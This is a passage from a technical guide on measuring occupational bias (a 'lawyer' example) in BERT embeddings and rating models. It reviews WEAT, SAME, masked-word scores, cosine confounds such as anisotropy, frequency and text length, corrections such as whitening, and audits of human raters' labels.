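SAME(w) = cos(w, mean of A − mean of B) = s(w, A, B) / |mean of A − mean of B|

In the toy example, "conscientious" becomes (0.8, −0.6) and "careless" becomes (0.8, 0.6). Their difference is (0, −1.2), which has length 1.2, so the SAME score of "lawyer" is −0.96 / 1.2 = −0.8.

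The division matters when a tester compares encoders. If an encoder places the two lists close together, s must be small for every occupation, even one that leans strongly to one side. SAME can range from −1 to 1 for any encoder. Rakivnenko and colleagues describe Amazon's embedding model as more sharply biased than one from the company AI21, because its most female-associated occupation scored about 0.150 and AI21's about 0.035. If these scores are undivided differences in similarity, as their description suggests, some of the contrast may come from how far apart each model places "woman" and "man". A tester who compared the original BERT with a version fine-tuned on ratings would face the same problem.

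Within one encoder, SAME only divides every score by the same number, so in the five-occupation example "lawyer" would still have the lowest score and p would still be 0.2.

SAME also avoids the principal component by averaging each list. Xiao and Li's results support averaging. On their main metric, a direction computed from simple averages scored 0.87, compared with 0.77 and 0.58 for two methods that train a classifier to separate the classes.

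For a whole set of occupations, Schröder and colleagues average the absolute values of the scores and add two other figures. The "skew" is the average with signs kept, and measures whether occupations in general lean one way. The "stereotype" is based on the standard deviation, and measures how much occupations differ from each other. If BERT placed every occupation slightly closer to the careless words, there would be a skew but no reason to suspect a bias against lawyers in particular.

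### Masked-word probabilities

A tester can also look directly at BERT's predictions of missing words. Kurita and colleagues introduced a log-probability score for this. Applied to the lawyer example, it takes three steps:

1. Find the probability that BERT gives to "careless" in "The lawyer is ___".
2. Find its probability in "The ___ is ___", where the occupation is blank too. This is the prior, which reflects how common the word is in such a sentence.
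3. Divide the first probability by the prior and take the natural logarithm.

A positive result means that "lawyer" makes "careless" more probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "thorough" has a probability of 0.0012 after "The lawyer is" and "careless" has 0.0004. If their priors are 0.0004 and 0.0002, much of this gap exists without the word "lawyer". Adding "lawyer" triples the probability of "thorough", for a score of 1.10, and doubles that of "careless", for a score of 0.69. The difference between the scores, 0.41, measures how much more strongly BERT associates "lawyer" with "thorough" than with "careless".

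Suppose that "architect" also triples the probability of "thorough" but leaves "careless" unchanged. Its association with thoroughness is 1.10, so the association for "lawyer" is 0.69 lower, even though BERT associates both occupations with thoroughness. The priors cancel in this comparison because it uses the same two trait words for both occupations.

Kurita and colleagues used the score mainly for gender, leaving the person word blank and comparing "he" with "she" in sentences such as "___ is a programmer". The prior does matter here because "he" and "she" are not equally probable to begin with. They also ran five of the original WEAT comparisons on BERT, including career and family words for men and women, and pleasant and unpleasant words for flowers and insects. They found no significant association at p < 0.01 using WEAT, not even for flowers and insects, but found a significant one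 in all five comparisons using the log-probability score.

The contrast between the two methods is a little smaller than it sounds. WEAT's effect sizes on BERT were all positive, from 0.50 to 1.00, and those of the log-probability score ranged from 0.85 to 1.13. Kurita and colleagues also had to drop words missing from BERT's vocabulary, which left only five African American names and made significance harder to reach. WEAT may have detected some of the same associations, but too weakly to confirm them.

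Their results for traits are another reason to score both poles. BERT associated 80.0% of 234 positive traits more strongly with "he" than with "she", but it did the same for 78.9% of 292 negative traits.

They also checked whether the score is related to how a model built on BERT behaves. A small classifier used BERT embeddings to decide which of two people a pronoun referred to, or neither. It gave "neither" an average probability of 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones, although the training data contained equal numbers of each. It was also more likely to choose "neither" for female pronouns in texts on topics that BERT associated with men. This correlation was clearly significant but weak, at 0.21.

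#### Comparison with the workforce

Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, applied the log-probability score to 60 professions. They used American workforce figures to choose 20 held almost entirely by women, 20 held almost entirely by men, and 20 split about evenly. They then put the professions into five sentence templates with 18 words for people, such as "my mother". The table gives the average scores for the smaller BERT.

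| Professions | Share of women in the workforce | Female words | Male words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly women | 88.3–98.7% | 0.50 | −0.68 |
| Balanced | 48.5–53.3% | −0.35 | 0.05 |
| Mostly men | 0.7–3.3% | −0.83 | 0.16 |

A score of −0.83 means that naming a typically male profession reduces the probability of a female word to about 44% of its prior. BERT's associations match the workforce in the top and bottom rows but not in the balanced row. Women hold about half of the jobs in that row, but naming one still makes female words less probable and hardly affects male words. So a tester who finds an association for "lawyer" in BERT cannot assume that it reflects facts about the occupation.

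The same method failed in German. Female words scored about 2.1 and male words about 1.4 in all three groups, regardless of the workforce's actual gender balance. German nouns for professions have masculine and feminine forms, and the ending reveals the gender of the missing word, so the score was measuring grammar. Xiao and Li looked for a grammatical direction in Spanish and French to try to separate this effect from social stereotypes.

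English words like "lawyer" have no such endings, but words with a second meaning still cause problems, as "taper" did in Bartl and colleagues' data. The researchers also had to mask each part of longer job titles separately.

A log-probability score comes from the part of BERT that turns embeddings into predicted words, which developers of a rating model usually replace with the rating head. A high score therefore shows that BERT has learned the association, but not that the pooled embedding contains it in a form the rating head will use.

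### Testing the measures on a planted bias

Nobody knows the true strength of an association in ordinary BERT, so nobody can say which measure is right. Schröder and colleagues solved this by introducing biases of known size. They assigned each of 258 occupations a probability of appearing with a male pronoun, for example 60% for "nurse". They put the occupations into 30 templates, chose the pronouns at random according to those probabilities, and fine-tuned BERT to predict the pronouns. They produced 330 models by varying the average and spread of the probabilities.

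To check whether a model had learned its planted bias, they had it fill in pronouns in 20 new templates. They kept the model only if its predictions matched the training data with an R² above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. They then calculated the cosine scores for each occupation and compared them with the planted probabilities.

| Measure | Average R² with the planted bias, by occupation | Variation between models with the same planted bias |
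|---|---|---|
| Association score s | about 0.4 | 0.150 |
| SAME | about 0.4 | 0.121 |
| Direct Bias | about 0.1 | 0.306 |
| Masked-word probabilities | above 0.7 (required) | 0.096 |

The association score and SAME have the same R² because they differ only by a constant within each model. Both did much better than Direct Bias, and SAME was more stable across models that should have given the same result. Direct Bias seems to have done poorly because it uses the principal component. In the models where it did much worse than SAME, the principal component was on average about 18 degrees from the simple average, compared with 11 degrees in models where the two scores did about equally well.

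Masked-word probabilities perform best, but the comparison favours them. The researchers trained the models to fill in pronouns, the same task this measure uses, and discarded every model in which the measure failed. A model could learn that task partly by changing how it processes the blank, with little change to the embedding of the occupation. A cosine score for the occupation would then miss the bias because that embedding contained little of it. Schröder and colleagues suggest another explanation, that some models may represent the bias in a non-linear way that cosines can't capture.

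An R² of 0.4 is reason enough to distrust the cosine score for a single occupation such as "lawyer". The R² also varied widely between models, so a tester with only one model cannot tell whether the cosine score works well in it. If the cosine score shows no association, but the log-probability score for "lawyer" is well below the scores for the comparison occupations, the cosine result is weak evidence that BERT is neutral.

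Schröder and colleagues also recalculated the measures on random halves of the list of occupations. WEAT's effect size changed by about 4% of its range on average, and SAME by less than 0.2%. They think WEAT changed more because it requires the researcher to divide the occupations into two groups beforehand.

### Measurements on other encoders

Most of these figures are for the original BERT and date from 2019 to 2021, and they may not hold for other encoders, even closely related ones. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) measured gender bias in seven encoders using 60 occupations. For each occupation, they compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in 51 sentences such as "___ dreams of being a full-time lawyer", and of "his" and "her" in 51 others. They took the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, averaged it over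 the sentences, dropped the sign, and averaged the results over occupations. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means that one pronoun is typically twice as probable as the other.

| Encoder | "He" and "she" | "His" and "her" |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 1.27 | 2.51 |
| BERT, larger | 1.98 | 2.55 |
| DistilBERT | 0.63 | 2.09 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 0.79 | 1.81 |
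| ALBERT, smaller | 0.62 | 2.58 |
| ALBERT, larger | 0.25 | 2.26 |

These scores don't correct for the model's prior preference for one pronoun. A model that preferred "he" equally for every occupation would get a high score, so the table mixes this general preference with stereotypes about particular occupations. Hossain and colleagues also note that RoBERTa and ALBERT split some occupation words into pieces, which can distort the probabilities.

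Even so, the two columns show that we can learn little about an encoder from a single score. The larger ALBERT has by far the lowest score for "he" and "she", but it scores higher than DistilBERT and both versions of RoBERTa for "his" and "her". Size doesn't reliably predict the score either, since for "he" and "she" the larger BERT scores higher than the smaller one, while the larger RoBERTa and ALBERT score lower than their smaller versions. Replacing the smaller BERT with the smaller RoBERTa would reduce the score for "his" and "her" from 2.51 to 1.58 but raise the score for "he" and "she" from 1.27 to 1.64.

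## When cosine similarity gives a false result

A cosine score can miss an association that BERT has learned, as it did for many of the biases that Schröder and colleagues planted. It can also show a false association, because the angle between two embeddings depends partly on things unrelated to meaning, such as word frequency and text length. A tester who finds "lawyer" close to "careless" has to rule these out before attributing the result to the pretraining text.

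### A direction that all embeddings share

Suppose two words have the vectors u = (10, 1) and v = (10, −1). Their dot product is 100 − 1 = 99 and each has length √101, so their cosine is 99 / 101, or about 0.98, which makes the words look nearly identical. The cosine is this high because both vectors have the same large first number. Subtracting the shared part, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

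Real embeddings also have a large shared part, which is why they are anisotropic. The simplest check is the average cosine between random words or texts, which would be close to 0 without a shared direction. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured an average of 0.82 in the last layer of the smaller BERT, and 0.997 in GPT-2, an early text generator. So a cosine of 0.8 between "lawyer" and "careless" may be no higher than the BERT average for two random words.

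A shared part that is the same for every word does limited harm to an association score. Suppose the vectors for "lawyer" and "careless" are both (10, 1) and the vector for "conscientious" is (10, −1). The score of "lawyer" is its cosine similarity to "conscientious" minus its cosine similarity to "careless", which is 0.98 − 1 = −0.02. After subtracting the shared 10 from each first coordinate, the score is −1 − 1 = −2. The shared part made the score a hundred times smaller but did not change its sign, and WEAT's effect size largely undoes the shrinkage because it divides by the spread of the scores. False findings become likely when the large first coordinate varies from word to word.

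### A few outsized dimensions

In BERT, some dimensions contribute much more to cosine similarity than others. A cosine is a sum with one term for each of the 768 numbers, or dimensions, in the embeddings, so we can calculate how much each dimension contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In BERT's second-to-last layer, a single dimension supplied 88% of the average cosine, and the next largest supplied 0.3%. In word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed embedding, the largest dimension supplied only 3%.

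Timkey and van Schijndel then deleted the largest dimension and recalculated the cosines. The new cosines explained only about 5% of the variance in the old ones in the second-to-last layer and 21% in the last layer, but more than 99% in BERT's input embeddings, before any of the 12 layers. This means that one of the 768 dimensions largely determines which words look similar in the late layers. They found that such dimensions often respond strongly to full stops and to the first token of the input, which have nothing to do with a word's meaning.

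An invented example shows how an outsized dimension can make cosine similarity misleading. Each word has two numbers. The first is the outsized dimension, which is unrelated to character, and the second is positive for carelessness and negative for conscientiousness. "Conscientious" is (10, −1) and "careless" is (2, 1).

| Occupation | Cosine with "conscientious" | Cosine with "careless" | Association score |
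|---|---|---|---|
| lawyer (10, 1) | 0.98 | 0.93 | +0.05 |
| architect (10, −1) | 1.00 | 0.85 | +0.15 |
| actuary (2, 1) | 0.85 | 1.00 | −0.15 |

"Lawyer" has a positive score even though its second number indicates carelessness. Comparing it with "architect" gives the right answer, because the two have the same first number and "lawyer" scores 0.11 lower. Comparing it with "actuary" gives the wrong answer, because "actuary" scores 0.20 lower even though the second numbers indicate that the two are equally careless. So a comparison occupation protects against an outsized dimension only if its value on that dimension is similar to that of the occupation being tested.

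Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by checking whether the corrected similarities were closer to people's ratings of word pairs:

- Centring subtracts the average embedding of a large sample of text. It helped in most models, but it leaves a dimension that varies a lot still varying a lot.
- Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation. It was the most successful method, and improved on raw cosine everywhere except in BERT's early layers.
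- Removing the top principal components generally worked, but the result depended heavily on how many were removed.
- Replacing each number by its rank within the embedding helped in every layer of every model, though often less than standardising.

Standardising is a sensible default for BERT's late layers. It requires running a sample of ordinary text through the same encoder, and it gives every dimension equal weight, including those that barely vary and may contain mostly noise.

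### Whitening before WEAT

Whitening goes a step further than standardising and also removes the correlations between dimensions, so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction. For an embedding x, the version that Ono and colleagues used computes

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where μ is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. They estimated both from up to 100,000 passages of Wikipedia text for BERT, and represented each test word by its average embedding over up to 20 sentences. They ran the ten original WEAT tests on seven models, before and after whitening.

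Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. Five of these 22 changes were in BERT. The table shows BERT's effect sizes, with an asterisk for p < 0.05.

| WEAT test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.69* | 1.10* |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.34 | 1.11* |
| White and Black names, pleasant and unpleasant, first version | 0.55* | −0.30 |
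| The same, second version | 1.19* | 0.31 |
| The same, third version | 1.18* | 0.41 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 0.99* | 1.21* |
| Maths and arts, male and female | 1.54* | 1.51* |
| Science and arts, male and female | 0.48 | 1.15* |
| Mental and physical disease, temporary and permanent | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Young and old names, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.45* | 1.00* |

One BERT result changed sign, but its new value of −0.30 is not significant. The clearest reversal was in GPT-2, where the effect size for instruments and weapons went from −0.87 to 1.05. The −0.87 counts as "not significant" only because the test is one-sided. Its p-value of 0.9993 is strong evidence that GPT-2's raw embeddings place weapons closer than instruments to the pleasant words. Almost nobody would defend that as a fact about English, so raw cosine was probably wrong.

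Results like this are the best argument for whitening. Whitening strengthened the two associations in BERT that nearly everyone would expect, for flowers and for instruments. It also raised the correlation between BERT's cosine similarities and people's ratings of word pairs, from 0.56 to 0.66 on one set and from 0.41 to 0.47 on another.

The race results are harder to interpret because there is no agreed right answer. BERT may never have associated Black names with unpleasant words as strongly as raw cosine similarity indicated, or whitening may have weakened a real association. The three race tests are also not independent, since two of them use the same names. Ono and colleagues warn against treating the lost results as evidence that models are less biased than people thought.

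Whitening lowered BERT's correlation with people's ratings of sentence pairs from 0.63 to 0.58. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that full whitening made every model in its comparison worse, while correcting a single direction gave small but reliable gains where the shared part was large. That study used a different whitening formula, but the two formulas differ only by a rotation, which leaves every cosine unchanged, so the disagreement more likely comes from the models and tasks. Ono and colleagues also used only one reference corpus and one setting for numerical stability, so nobody knows how much the table depends on these choices. They recommend reporting results with and without whitening, which is good advice for the lawyer test.

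### Ranks instead of cosine

Comparing vectors by the ranks of their values limits the influence of an unusually large dimension and requires no reference corpus. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 2, 3, 4) and (100, 4, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.999, although their last four numbers run in opposite orders. Their ranks from smallest to largest are (5, 1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 4, 3, 2, 1), which have a correlation of 0. The large number still has some influence, since the correlation would be −1 without it, but in an embedding with 768 dimensions one extreme rank has very little effect.

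*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested when a rank measure works better than cosine similarity. It compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders and seven datasets of sentence pairs, which people had labelled for similarity, paraphrase or inference. The answer depended on the share of an encoder's total variance in its most variable dimension. In the nine encoders where this share was above 1%, the rank measure's correlation with human labels was on average 0.053 higher than cosine's. In the other ten, no measure was usefully better than cosine.

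To check the cause, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance from the nine crowded encoders. Cosine's average correlation with the labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42, and the other measures' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%. In the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten directions lowered cosine's performance by 0.014, because those directions contained useful information.

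BERT is only just in the crowded group, with a share of 1.5% compared with 41% for GPT-2. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a single dimension dominated cosine, but they examined individual tokens. Parupudi averaged all the tokens in a sentence, which probably dilutes the extreme values of a few. If so, outsized dimensions are a bigger problem for a test on the word "lawyer" than for a comparison of whole texts. Parupudi ran no bias tests, so for the lawyer question ranks are best treated as an easy second measurement.

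### Word frequency

Cosine similarity between BERT embeddings is systematically too low for common words. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used pairs of sentences that share a word, which experts had labelled by whether the word has the same meaning in both. The researchers chose the cosine threshold that best separated same-meaning pairs from different-meaning pairs. Among the most common words, the experts judged 54% of pairs to have the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above the threshold. Frequency still had an effect after the researchers controlled for how many meanings a word has.

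They attribute this to how widely a word's embeddings are scattered. They collected ten embeddings for each of 39,621 words and calculated the radius of the smallest ball containing all ten. The radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. The embeddings of a common word tend to be more scattered, so fewer of them lie at a small angle to any given word's embedding.

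An association score subtracts one cosine from another, which cancels some of the effect of word frequency, but not all of it if the trait lists also differ in frequency. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*. They randomly shuffled all the words in English Wikipedia, which kept each word's frequency but destroyed every association, and trained two types of older, non-contextual embeddings on the result. Common words still appeared to be associated with men, probably because the words in the male list were much more common than those in the female list. In that corpus, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. The same could happen in the lawyer test if the careless words were rarer than the conscientious ones. A rare occupation might then seem careless only because it is rare.

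Word frequency can produce a false result even when outside data seem to support it. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) trained word2vec on tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas and used WEAT to measure how strongly each area's tweets associated Black names with unpleasant words. The scores correlated at 0.23 with residents' average implicit bias on a psychological test, and this barely changed after controls for poverty, education, population and region. But when the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones, the coefficient fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant. Positive words are more common than negative ones, and word2vec tends to place rare words together, so rare names end up near unpleasant words.

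None of the five relationships tested remained significant after controlling for name frequency. The paper concludes that name frequency explains all five, which is a little too strong. A relationship can lose significance without being zero, and the coefficient for residential segregation only shrank from −0.19 to −0.12.

These two studies used older embeddings, and repeating the shuffling experiment on BERT would require pretraining it again. A tester can instead score several dozen occupations, plot the scores against the logarithm of each occupation's frequency in Wikipedia, and see whether "lawyer" is well below the trend. Correcting the cosines directly is less promising. When Zhou and colleagues added frequency to a linear model that predicted human similarity ratings from cosine, the variance it explained rose only from 44.3% to 44.6%. The survey *Word Embedding for Social Sciences*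 (2022) reports that a method that adjusts an embedding's length for frequency solves the problem, but matching the occupations by frequency is simpler and easier to check.

### Text length

Text length affects cosine similarity when a tester compares whole texts, such as crime stories about lawyers and crime stories about teachers. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, then averaged the token embeddings from DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. The average cosine between comments rose steadily from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. The writers and topics were the same at every length, so the comments seemed to become more alike only because they were longer.

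The increase is eight times as large as an effect Liu had reported in an earlier study, in which conservative users' comments seemed to become more uniform after ChatGPT appeared. To see how much of that finding came from length, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, from any group and any month. These placebo data reproduced 81% of the difference between conservative and liberal users. Length can also affect encoders trained to compare sentences. Of the two they tested, one was nearly unaffected, but in the other the average cosine rose from 0.45 to 0.61.

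The proposed test sentences mostly avoid this problem because swapping "lawyer" for "architect" hardly changes their length. The problem can affect CEAT and other tests on natural text. If stories about lawyers are longer than stories about teachers, the lawyer stories' embeddings will be closer to the common direction and so to almost everything else. To control for length, the tester can compare only texts of similar length, or run the same placebo, replacing each lawyer story with a random story of the same length.

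Liu and Shu also found a serious problem with centring, which reversed the result of an experiment they reanalysed. In that experiment, writers who received a story idea from an AI produced stories more similar to each other than writers who worked alone. The raw embeddings of all three encoders showed this effect. After centring, the cosines for all three showed the opposite, with AI-assisted stories appearing less similar by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations.

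The AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall average, so subtracting that average left only short remainders. Calculating a cosine scales every remainder to the same length, which turns small random differences into large angles. Likewise, if "lawyer" were close to the average of the reference embeddings, its centred cosines would be mostly noise. A tester who centres embeddings should therefore check the length of each remainder and distrust the score of any occupation whose remainder is much shorter than the others'.

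### Word pieces, layers and pooling

The tester has to get one embedding from the pieces of a split word, but the choice of method may not matter much. Zhou and colleagues averaged the pieces and reported nearly identical results when they used only the first, although they measured similarity of meaning, not bias. A bigger concern is that split words are usually rare, so a difference between split and unsplit occupation names may be caused by word frequency.

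Shared spelling could also inflate cosine similarity. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 embedding models on physical measurements, where the right answer is known. In the two models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". Across the models, similarity was strongly associated with overlap between the character strings. "Social worker" might therefore score well on conscientiousness because the list of trait words contains "hardworking". The safest approach is to use only occupations and trait words that BERT keeps whole, and to avoid shared stems. This excludes many rare occupations, but frequency matching would exclude most of them anyway.

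Researchers have often concluded that BERT's late layers represent word meaning worse than its middle layers, because late-layer cosines agree less with human ratings. Timkey and van Schijndel corrected for the few dimensions whose large values dominate the cosine, and found that the late layers then agreed with the ratings about as well as the middle ones, and sometimes better. So if "lawyer" seems associated with carelessness in layer 6 but neutral in layer 12, the tester should standardise both layers before concluding that the association has disappeared.

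Mixing pooling methods can cause similar confusion. Liu's earlier study measured the overall trend with averaged token embeddings, but measured long-standing users with the classification token's embedding. It found no change among these users and attributed the trend to newcomers. Liu and Shu point out that the two results were not on the same scale. To explain a rating model's behaviour, a tester should use the same layer and pooling method as the model.

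### Can cosine be arbitrary?

A more basic problem is that the cosine between two embeddings can change while the model's predictions stay the same. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for simple linear models of the kind that recommend films. Such a model has an embedding for each user and each film, and predicts a user's interest in a film from the dot product of the two. Multiplying the first number in every film embedding by 10 and dividing the first number in every user embedding by 10 leaves every dot product, and therefore every prediction, unchanged, but it changes the cosines. Two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. After the multiplication they are at (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. Dividing the films' first numbers by 10 instead would give −0.98.

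Whether the embeddings can be rescaled freely depends on how the model is trained. Training usually includes a penalty that keeps the learned values small. If the penalty applies to the product of the two sets of embeddings, any rescaling is equally good, so the cosines are arbitrary. If it applies to each set separately, only one scaling is best, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues note that whether these unique cosines are the best measure of similarity is still an open question.

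Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove that cosine similarity can give arbitrary results in linear models. They do not prove this for deep networks, but expect similar or worse problems there. Part of their argument applies to BERT's last layer, which ends by multiplying each dimension by a learned factor. The next step multiplies the result by learned weights. If the factor for one dimension were ten times as large and the matching weights ten times as small, BERT would predict the same missing words. So its predictions alone do not determine the scale of each dimension, which also depends on training settings.

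BERT's cosines can still be meaningful even though they depend on the scale that training happened to give each dimension. For example, the moral direction that Schramowski and colleagues found in a version of BERT would be very unlikely to match human judgments if the scales were random. But this dependence is a good reason to standardise the embeddings, which removes the differences in scale.

### What the rating head uses

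Because of the same freedom, a cosine score can differ from the behaviour of a rating model. Cosine similarity uses each dimension at its existing scale, while a trained rating head has its own weight for each. Suppose the pooled embeddings of three otherwise identical texts are the invented ones given earlier for lawyer, architect and actuary, and the head has learned the weights W = (0, −0.1).

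| Comparison | Cosine between the texts | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|
| lawyer (10, 1) and architect (10, −1) | 0.98 | −0.2 |
| lawyer (10, 1) and actuary (2, 1) | 0.93 | 0 |

The more similar pair has the larger occupation gap because the head gives no weight to the very large first dimension and uses the small second one. A strong cosine association may therefore have no effect on the ratings, and an association too weak to measure may produce the whole gap.

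The corrections in this section change how similarity is measured but leave the model as it was. Centring subtracts the same vector from both texts' embeddings, so its effect cancels in the difference between their ratings. After whitening, a head with suitably adjusted weights gives exactly the same ratings as before. Even if whitening removes an association between "lawyer" and "careless", the rating model may still mark lawyers down as much as before.

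A dimension's scale can still matter somewhat to a head, because training usually starts with small weights and often penalises large ones, which makes a large dimension easier to use than a small one. Some evidence also suggests that BERT uses its outsized dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, another text model, removing the dimensions that dominated cosine barely changed the predictions. In BERT's last layer, the mismatch between a dimension's effect on cosine and its effect on predictions was milder. But BERT was predicting missing words, and a head trained on ratings may use different dimensions.

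A trained probe, a small model that learns its own weights for a task, comes closer than cosine similarity to what a head does. Opitz and Michail trained a probe to predict the distance between two physical measurements from the difference between their embeddings. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, the average score was 0.33 for cosine similarity and 0.36 for the probe. One model improved from 0.36 to 0.48, so its embeddings contained information that cosine similarity did not capture. But five of the 24 models did worse with the probe, one of them by 0.09, and a probe trained on ten trait words would be even more likely to learn accidental patterns.

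### Controls to run before believing a score

1. **Random word sets.** Replace the two trait lists with random lists of adjectives of similar frequency, several hundred times, and calculate how far "lawyer" is from the comparison occupations each time. Use SAME, because random lists are usually closer together than opposite traits. If the real difference is not among the most extreme few percent, it may have nothing to do with conscientiousness.
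2. **Frequency-matched occupations.** Compare "lawyer" with at least 19 occupations that are about as common in Wikipedia and that BERT does not split.
3. **Centred embeddings.** Repeat the test after centring and after standardising, and report these results next to the raw ones. If the sign changes, treat the direction of the association as unknown until the cause is clear.
4. **Several layers.** Include the layer that the rating head reads and at least two earlier ones, all standardised.
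5. **A second kind of probe.** Calculate the log-probability score for the same occupations and trait words. It does not use cosines, so agreement between the two is much stronger evidence than agreement between two versions of a cosine score.

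## Measuring what the readers believe and what their labels say

An association in BERT that survives these controls is only a possible cause of the lawyer gap, because the readers may have held the same view of lawyers and the model could have learned it from their ratings. A tester can investigate the readers in four ways: compare their ratings of texts about lawyers with those of similar texts about other people, give them the same test sentences as the model, ask them what they think of lawyers, and find out how the public sees lawyers. Only the first method uses the labels that trained the model. The others measure beliefs, which may not have affected the labels.

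### Auditing the labels

The simplest audit compares the average rating of training texts that mention a lawyer with the average of the other texts. Suppose these are 0.40 and 0.60. The readers may still have been fair, if the lawyers in those texts behaved worse than the other people. To check, the tester can pair each lawyer text with a text in which someone in another occupation behaves similarly, and calculate

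label gap = mean of (rating of the lawyer text − rating of its match)

Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales did this for gender in *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024). They used a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask other users whether they were in the wrong. In 33,421 posts whose posters gave their age and gender, the odds of a verdict against the poster were 2.21 times as high for men as for women. Either the readers were harder on men or the men posted about worse behaviour.

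To separate these explanations, Betti and colleagues paired posts by men with posts by women that told similar stories. They measured similarity with text embeddings, and required that paired posts share a broad topic and that their writers be at most five years apart in age. They also trained a BERT model to estimate from the text the probability that the writer was a man, and paired only posts with similar estimates. To keep the model from relying on phrases such as "my wife", they swapped the gendered words in a random half of cases during training.

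With the strictest matching, readers' verdicts on men and women did not differ significantly. A looser limit gave 699 pairs, in which readers ruled against the man 6 percentage points more often than against the woman (95% confidence interval 2 to 10). Raters who knew the forum then checked 100 of these pairs. In the 63% that they considered similar, the difference was 3 points and not significant, but in the others it was 30 points. Betti and colleagues conclude that the remaining difference came from poor matches and that readers were not biased by the author's gender. The exception was posts about friendship and relationships, where men received harsher verdicts.

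The stories clearly explain part of the original difference, since the odds ratio fell from 2.21 to 1.52 in the matched pairs. But the paper's title overstates the result. For the similar pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from −10 to 16 points, so a substantial bias against men is still possible. The raters' scores also did not correlate significantly with the embedding distance, so a stricter limit on distance may not have removed the bad matches.

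A tester who applies this method to lawyers should blank out the occupation before calculating the embeddings, because otherwise the word "lawyer" will affect which texts match. People should also check a sample of the pairs. The corpus may contain too few lawyers for a precise estimate. With 30 pairs whose differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.07 on either side of the estimate.

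The unmatched gap is also worth reporting because a model trains on unmatched texts. It can learn to mark lawyers down from the raw difference of 0.20 even if the matched gap is zero. In that case the difference probably comes from the rated texts, and replacing the readers would not help.

### Giving readers the test sentences

An experiment avoids the matching problem because the tester controls the texts. Readers rate the neutral sentences from the proposed test set, such as "The lawyer returned the call on Thursday", and the tester compares the occupation gap in their ratings with the model's. The original readers are the best participants. If they are unavailable, the tester should recruit new ones in the same way and give them the same instructions and slider.

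Each reader should see each frame only once, with a randomly chosen occupation. Someone who rates "The lawyer returned the call" right after "The architect returned the call" can guess the purpose of the study and may hide a prejudice. Some sentences should describe ambiguous conduct, such as missing a deadline after the court published the wrong date. A prejudice may have little effect on how readers judge a returned phone call but a large effect on whether they accept an excuse.

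The ratings are not independent, because some readers rate everyone highly and some sentences make anyone look good. A mixed model allows for this:

rating = β₀ + β₁L + u + v + e

L is 1 if the sentence names a lawyer and 0 if it names a comparison occupation, so β₁ is the readers' occupation gap. The random term u is the reader's general tendency to rate high or low, v is the tendency of the text, apart from the occupation, to be rated high or low, and e is the remaining noise. The model estimates how much u and v vary instead of treating every rating as independent.

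This version assumes that the lawyer gap, β₁, is the same for every reader. To relax this, the tester can replace β₁ with β₁ + w, where w is a random term for how far a reader's own gap is from the average. If readers differ and the model omits w, the confidence interval for β₁ will be too narrow. The gap can also vary between texts, and four frames are too few to estimate that variation, so the experiment needs perhaps 20. Adding readers cannot make up for having too few comparison occupations, just as adding sentences could not in the encoder test.

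If the model's gap is −0.25 and the readers' gap is −0.20, the readers' prejudice is large enough to explain most of the model's gap, although BERT may have contributed. If the readers' gap is instead −0.01, their judgments of these sentences are an unlikely source, and the tester should look at BERT, the rated texts and the training of the head. Readers may also mark lawyers down when the model does not, for example because the training texts hardly mention lawyers.

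### When readers show no significant gap

A nonsignificant result may mean that the readers have no prejudice or that the experiment was too small to detect it. Suppose 40 readers show an average gap of −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.04. The interval includes zero, so the gap is not significant, but it also includes −0.12, which would be nearly half of the model's gap. Reporting only "no significant gap among readers" would wrongly imply that they have no prejudice.

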